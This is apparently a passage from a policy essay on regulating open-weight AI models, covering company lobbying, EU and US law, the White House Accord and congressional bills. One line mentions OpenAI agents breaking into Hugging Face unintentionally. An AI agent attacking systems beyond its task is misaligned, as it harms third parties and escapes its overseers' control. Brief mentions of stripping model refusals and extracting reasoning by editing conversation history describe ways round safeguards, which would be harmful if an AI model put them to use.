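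Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied on the company's website that it had ever called for a ban. He conceded that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also thought a ban would fail because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, and criminals are unlikely to be among them. He called instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

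For the most capable open models, a mandatory test could still work much like a ban. Suppose an open and a closed model could both help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The closed model might pass because its developer can keep filters in place and watch for misuse, while the open model would fail because users can remove its safeguards. Treating the two differently would be reasonable because the danger is different, but it would also leave the market for the most capable models to developers of closed models, such as Anthropic. The rule's fairness would therefore depend on where the threshold was set and who ran the tests.

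David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using the safety argument to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nearly 200 American start-ups warned that a ban on Chinese open models would hand the market to Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026).

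Anthropic has spent heavily on federal lobbying. It reported $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). Its spending rose to nearly $2 million in the second quarter, when the company lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). These totals do not show how much of the lobbying concerned open weights.

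Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain by sales alone. It backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those terms. Anthropic's warnings may also have driven customers away. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which five of every 1,000 words in the company's 2026 statements concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. Critics said this talk helped bring about the US order in June that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which the company then switched off for everyone. Anthropic may not have foreseen that result, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have talked less about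 danger.

### Open-model developers and the hurry to release

Developers of open models are tempted to release early. Programmers build tools and fine-tuned versions around the models they already use, so an early release can keep users even after a slightly better model appears. Chinese developers have benefited most. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* called them "the global default for open-weight AI" in October 2026.

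Meta's recent changes of direction show how much strategy can influence a developer's decision to release weights. In April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights, after testing it under an updated safety framework (Fortune (2026)). In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would do the same for a version of Muse Spark in the coming weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented openness as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta may have had good evidence that the release was safe, but a company that has publicly promised a model within weeks will find it awkward to hold the model back if a late test goes badly.

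### The weakest link

One developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model, because attackers need only one copy. Suppose that ten developers can each train a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten do so is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A modest standard that every developer follows can do far more good than perfect conduct by one developer. Suppose ten developers are each 90% reliable and fail independently. The chance that none of them fails is about 35%. Making one developer perfectly reliable raises that chance only to about 39%, while making all ten 99% reliable raises it to about 90%.

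In practice, developers do not decide independently whether to release a model. This may make things worse, because one developer's release can make another's easier to justify, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss. While OpenAI was testing it, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them good enough at biology that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

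Comparing a model with those already available makes sense for a single release but can fail over a series. Suppose experts consider a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and the best open model scores 50. Four developers then release models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model only slightly improves on the best one available, yet the fourth model scores 62. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend that developers consider a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds.

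Restraint still gives defenders time to repair software. Distillation shortens that time, and Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced technical measures against distillation in October 2026, such as stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Measures like these protect Anthropic's revenue and also give defenders more time.

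The six American members of the Frontier Model Forum cannot solve this problem alone, because some of the most capable open models come from China. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Such limits could keep some dangerous weights private, but they would serve the Chinese government's purposes and could end if those purposes changed.

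### Developers as stewards

The five tests of a steward give different results for the two kinds of developer.

| Test | Closed-model developers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the risks | Yes, from testing and from watching how people use its models | Yes before release, much less afterwards |
| Has means to act | Over its own models, but not over anyone else's weights | Complete before release, very few afterwards |
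| Bears the cost of failure | Some, because victims can often identify the company | Little, because modified copies are hard to trace |
| Covers the whole problem | Strong on testing and safeguards, weak on how others run downloaded models | Can cover release and safeguards, but leaves much of deployment to users |
| Outsiders can correct it | Partly: reviewers advise and the company decides | Partly before release; a mistake is permanent afterwards |

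Without waiting for a law, a developer could do better on the last test by giving outside reviewers several weeks with a model, instead of an hour with its staff, and letting them postpone the release if they found serious danger. A company that sells a closed model would lose some revenue during the delay, and one that publishes weights might lose users to a faster competitor. Accepting such a loss to protect strangers would be better evidence of stewardship than publishing another framework that the developer can rewrite.

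## Standards led by governments

A government can make a developer and its competitors all accept such a loss. It can compel companies to hand over test results and give third parties who are harmed a right to sue. Members of a voluntary scheme, such as the alliance's proposed exchange for incident reports, can refuse to cooperate, and only a law could protect them from lawsuits based on what they report.

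Legal duties work only if companies expect someone to enforce them. In the earlier example of a dangerous model, a supplier that bore 10% of the harm to others lost 30 by withholding the model, so it had reason to release it. A fine changes that decision if its expected cost is above 30. The fine must therefore exceed 60 if the regulator catches half of all violations, and 300 if it catches one in ten.

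### When an open-weight model loses its European exemption

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. These developers must all have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from the documentation if they describe the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model under a free licence.

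The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free" strictly. A licence does not qualify as free if it forbids commercial use, charges for access or excludes companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licence did. The new licences that claim a share of users' revenue probably would not qualify either.

A model also loses the exemption, whatever its licence, if it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

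calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Many recent models consist of separate "experts" and use only a few of them at a time, so training takes much less compute. The table applies the formula to three open-weight models, using their developers' figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated calculations | Share of the EU threshold |
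|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |

The two Chinese models matched or beat Llama on most published tests, yet only Llama crossed the threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure before the model is tested, but it is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, but it must first identify the model.

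Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its developer, and so takes on these duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes an "uncensored" copy would normally have no such duties. The EU's protection for third parties therefore depends heavily on what the original developer does before release.

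### What Europe can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, 3% of sales at the current rate would be about $14 billion, so even a small chance of a fine matters. The Commission can also order a recall, but that would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Developers of models released before August 2025, including the three in the table, have until August 2027 to comply.

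In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendments do not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine model developers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use that power. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

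The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, covers hardware and software that can connect to a network, so it applies to chip designers, server makers and companies that sell agent software. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027 they will also have to sell products with secure default settings and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years.

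The law is less useful for the weights themselves. It defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers, so whether the file counts as software could be disputed. A company that sells an application built around a downloaded model is responsible for the security of the whole application, but this responsibility mainly protects the company's customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act also creates a legal category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as the Linux Foundation that support free software without selling it. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators cannot fine it. Nvidia might not qualify for this lighter treatment when it gives away OpenShell. According to the law's preamble, free software can count as commercial if the supplier intends to make money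 from related services, and a court might apply the same reasoning to software that helps sell chips.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive also changes the liability rules for products, including software, put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured by a faulty AI product might win compensation under the directive, but a hospital that lost its records to a criminal could not.

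The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament. One of the hardest problems is how to divide responsibility among the companies that stand between a model's developer and the person the model harms.

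### American policy from 2024 to early 2026

In a 2024 report, the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with indicators of danger and acting if the risks became serious enough. This plan was reasonable when the best open models were much weaker than today's, but it depended on the government building the expertise to notice when the situation had changed.

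The Trump administration promoted open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, left the decision to release a model to the developer and proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. In its open letter a year later, the industry asked for much the same. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) found a "strong preference" for open models as a way to encourage innovation and set global standards. The plan also called for government tests of Chinese models and of the most advanced American ones, but did not specify a test result that should stop a release.

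By June 2026 the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable available), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the government's testing.

### Kimi K3 and the limits on Chinese models

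The US government's support for open weights became a problem for it once the best open-weight model was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese models for stolen intellectual property, and the White House was considering limits on access to them. Moonshot still published K3's weights on 27 July.

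Whether Moonshot copied an American model is separate from whether K3 is dangerous. If it did, that model's developer lost something valuable. But K3 would be just as useful to a criminal if Moonshot had trained it without copying, and punishing Moonshot would not make hospitals safer from people who misuse the published weights.

A ban would also work less well on weights than on most foreign software. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies already in use. Antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognise new threats, so customers had good reason to switch. A downloaded copy of K3 works without any contact with Moonshot. The government could stop American clouds from offering the model and companies from using it openly, but it would have trouble finding a copy on someone's own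 server.

Masnick (2026), who criticized the idea of banning Chinese open-weight models, compared the arguments for a ban to those the US government had used against TikTok. The government did not ban the models that summer or autumn. A narrower rule, such as one that kept untested foreign models out of power stations, could protect users from hidden flaws without taking the models away from researchers and security teams. It would not stop attackers from using the models, because they would still have the weights.

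Meanwhile the administration was writing its own framework for reviewing advanced models. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July, as the department was finishing it. Newsquawk's *The White House does not plan to publicly release its new framework*, which summarises an Axios report, says that the White House then decided not to publish the framework and that Nvidia staff took part in meetings about it. Outsiders cannot see what Nvidia asked for or check whether the framework treats open weights differently, though the company may have given good technical advice.

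### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments in the two-page document:

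- Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor does the same.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and makes sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

The accord is voluntary. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

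The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

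The published descriptions of the accord include no exemption for open-weight models and no condition for publishing weights. If Nvidia trains a frontier model whose weights it intends to release, the commitment to monitor training should apply. After release, Nvidia can monitor only the copies it runs itself, so in practice the accord applies to an open-weight model mainly before its weights are published.

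Even that protection may come too late for some releases. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. Nvidia plans to publish the first Nemotron 4 model early in 2027, and could meet every deadline but still release the weights before its auditor has reported anything. The accord also gives the auditor no power to delay a release.

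The commitments Nvidia signed apply to companies that train and deploy models, so they cover its work as a model developer but do not require it to check who buys its chips. Many developers that publish weights, including Mistral, Amazon and all the Chinese companies, did not sign.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that Congress was considering at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. One of the bills, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, has no connection to the alliance's SAFE exchange.

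| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
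| Probable effect on open weights | The government could block a release it judged dangerous | No release of a covered model without approval | Tests before even internal use |

The last row assumes that publishing weights counts as releasing or deploying a model, which would be the natural reading. Hashim and colleagues do not mention open weights in their comparison, so how the bills treat them will depend on the bills' definitions. FRONTIER grew out of a June draft that defined both "model weight" and "material modification", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. If a bill defined modification broadly, a university might need an evaluation every time it fine-tuned a downloaded model, while too narrow a definition could let someone remove a model's safeguards and republish it without review.

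MONITOR's approval requirement suits open-weight models best, because the decision comes before release. With a closed model, the government can act after release, as it did in June, when its order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models.

SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would fit OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face well, since nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack. The rule is harder to apply to deliberate misuse. If a criminal tells a modified model to attack a hospital and it does, the user intended the attack, so a court would have to decide whether it was still "unintended" by the developer.

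The original version of FRONTIER varied a company's duties with its size, and one sponsor said the bill focused on only a handful of developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This spares start-ups a great deal of paperwork. But a small company can fine-tune a very capable downloaded model, and the publisher's size makes no difference to an attacker.

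California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the estimate above, training DeepSeek V3 took about 3% of California's threshold. The June draft in Congress would have overridden state rules on model development, including conditions for release, for three years, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

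### Slow laws and small agencies

Congress can draft a bill quickly, but passing one is harder. FRONTIER went from a discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A law may also take effect slowly. Most of SAFE AI's measures would begin 18 months after it passed, although emergency orders to stop a dangerous model would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, about a year after an open-weight model could match today's GPT-6 Astra models at hacking.

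Agencies also need enough staff to test models before companies release them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the agency's capacity to finish tests on time. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year and a team needs six weeks to test each one. Testing them all would take 120 weeks of work, so the agency would need at least three teams. A single team could test only eight or nine of the models, and developers could release the rest untested.

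A missed deadline is much more dangerous for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if a late test finds a serious problem. A better rule would let a closed model be released when the deadline passes but require open weights to wait, up to a fixed limit so that a slow agency could not block them forever.

Governments can build the necessary expertise, as Britain has done with AISI. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. But agencies must compete for staff with companies that can pay far more.

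### Lobbying over the text of a law

Companies that dislike a law can try to draft an alternative. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

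The episode weakens the assumption that closed-model developers always push for strict rules. It also shows that public criticism can improve a proposal, though the public saw this one only because someone leaked the text. The White House framework that Nvidia's staff discussed in private has not had that public criticism.

### Models from other countries

The EU applies its AI Act to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based, but it would struggle to fine a Chinese developer with no European office or bank account. The Commission could pressure hosting platforms and cloud providers in Europe, but users could still download the weights from elsewhere.

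A fair objection to strict national rules is that countries face the same weakest-link problem as developers. If the United States blocked a dangerous American release and China permitted a similar one, American developers would lose users with little gain in safety.

Agreement has become harder because governments treat open models as a way to gain influence. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for global cooperation and criticised the use of national security to restrict AI. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in the city. Lichtenberg describes the organization as a rival to American-led governance.

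### Governments that profit from chips

The US government has its own financial interest in chip sales. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433 million Intel shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, mostly with money it had already promised Intel as grants. Every $10 rise in Intel's share price makes that stake worth $4.3 billion more. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board in most cases, so it has little say in how Intel is run.

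The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The deal had little or no precedent, according to My Central Oregon's *What to know about the Trump administration’s deal with AI chipmakers*. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The government imposes export controls because it thinks some sales endanger national security, but under these arrangements it collects money for permitting such sales.

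The sums are small for a government. A 25% share of $10 billion in sales would bring in $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of federal revenue. Nvidia assumed in its latest outlook that it would make no data-centre computing sales in China that quarter, so the arrangement may currently bring in nothing from the company. Investment in data centres is probably a stronger influence, because it supports economic growth and share prices that voters notice. An administration that wants this investment to continue may be reluctant to restrict popular models, even if it doesn't consider its Intel shares.

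These interests have not prevented the US government from acting against chip makers. It has restricted exports that would have earned Nvidia billions, and in November it tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. But a regulator that decides whether a model can be released should not also have the job of increasing chip sales. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which both promotes and controls American exports. A separate agency, or a director whom the Commerce Secretary could not easily dismiss, would reduce this conflict of interest.

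### Governments as stewards

How much a government knows about a model depends on what it can demand from the developer. The European Commission can require documents and access from developers in its jurisdiction, whereas American reviews still rely mainly on developers' cooperation. Neither the Commission nor the US government can see how people use a model on their own machines, although governments do learn about attacks from victims, the police and intelligence agencies. They may keep some of this information secret to protect their sources, which leaves potential targets such as hospitals less able to prepare.

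Governments have the strongest means to act. They can forbid a model's release. Afterwards, they can order platforms to remove the model, require cloud providers to keep records, and prosecute people who misuse it. Only prosecution directly affects someone running a private copy, and it depends on finding the attacker in a country that will cooperate.

Governments have more reason than any company to care about third parties, because the victims are voters even if they aren't customers. They have less reason to care about victims abroad. An American official, for example, has little to lose if a model helps criminals attack hospitals in Kenya. Officials may also be too cautious, since voters will blame them for an attack that happens but may never hear about a useful model that officials blocked. A developer or supplier that stands to lose money from a block will point out the model's benefits,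 which is a good reason to let companies give evidence to the regulator.

A legislature could cover all five security tasks, but none has done so yet. European law comes closest, with rules on products, incident reports and the most powerful models, but it has a large gap in its coverage of people who remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. American states mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report incidents, and federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments.

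Outsiders can correct a government through elections, courts and public consultation if they know what it has decided. A company that loses a sale because of a published rule can challenge it, and usually has the lawyers to do so. A clinic that thinks a release was too risky has fewer options, and none of them can undo the release. It would help if a regulator had to publish its reasons and invite objections before approving the release of a very capable model's weights. The White House could start by publishing its framework for reviewing models, without any test details that would help an attacker.
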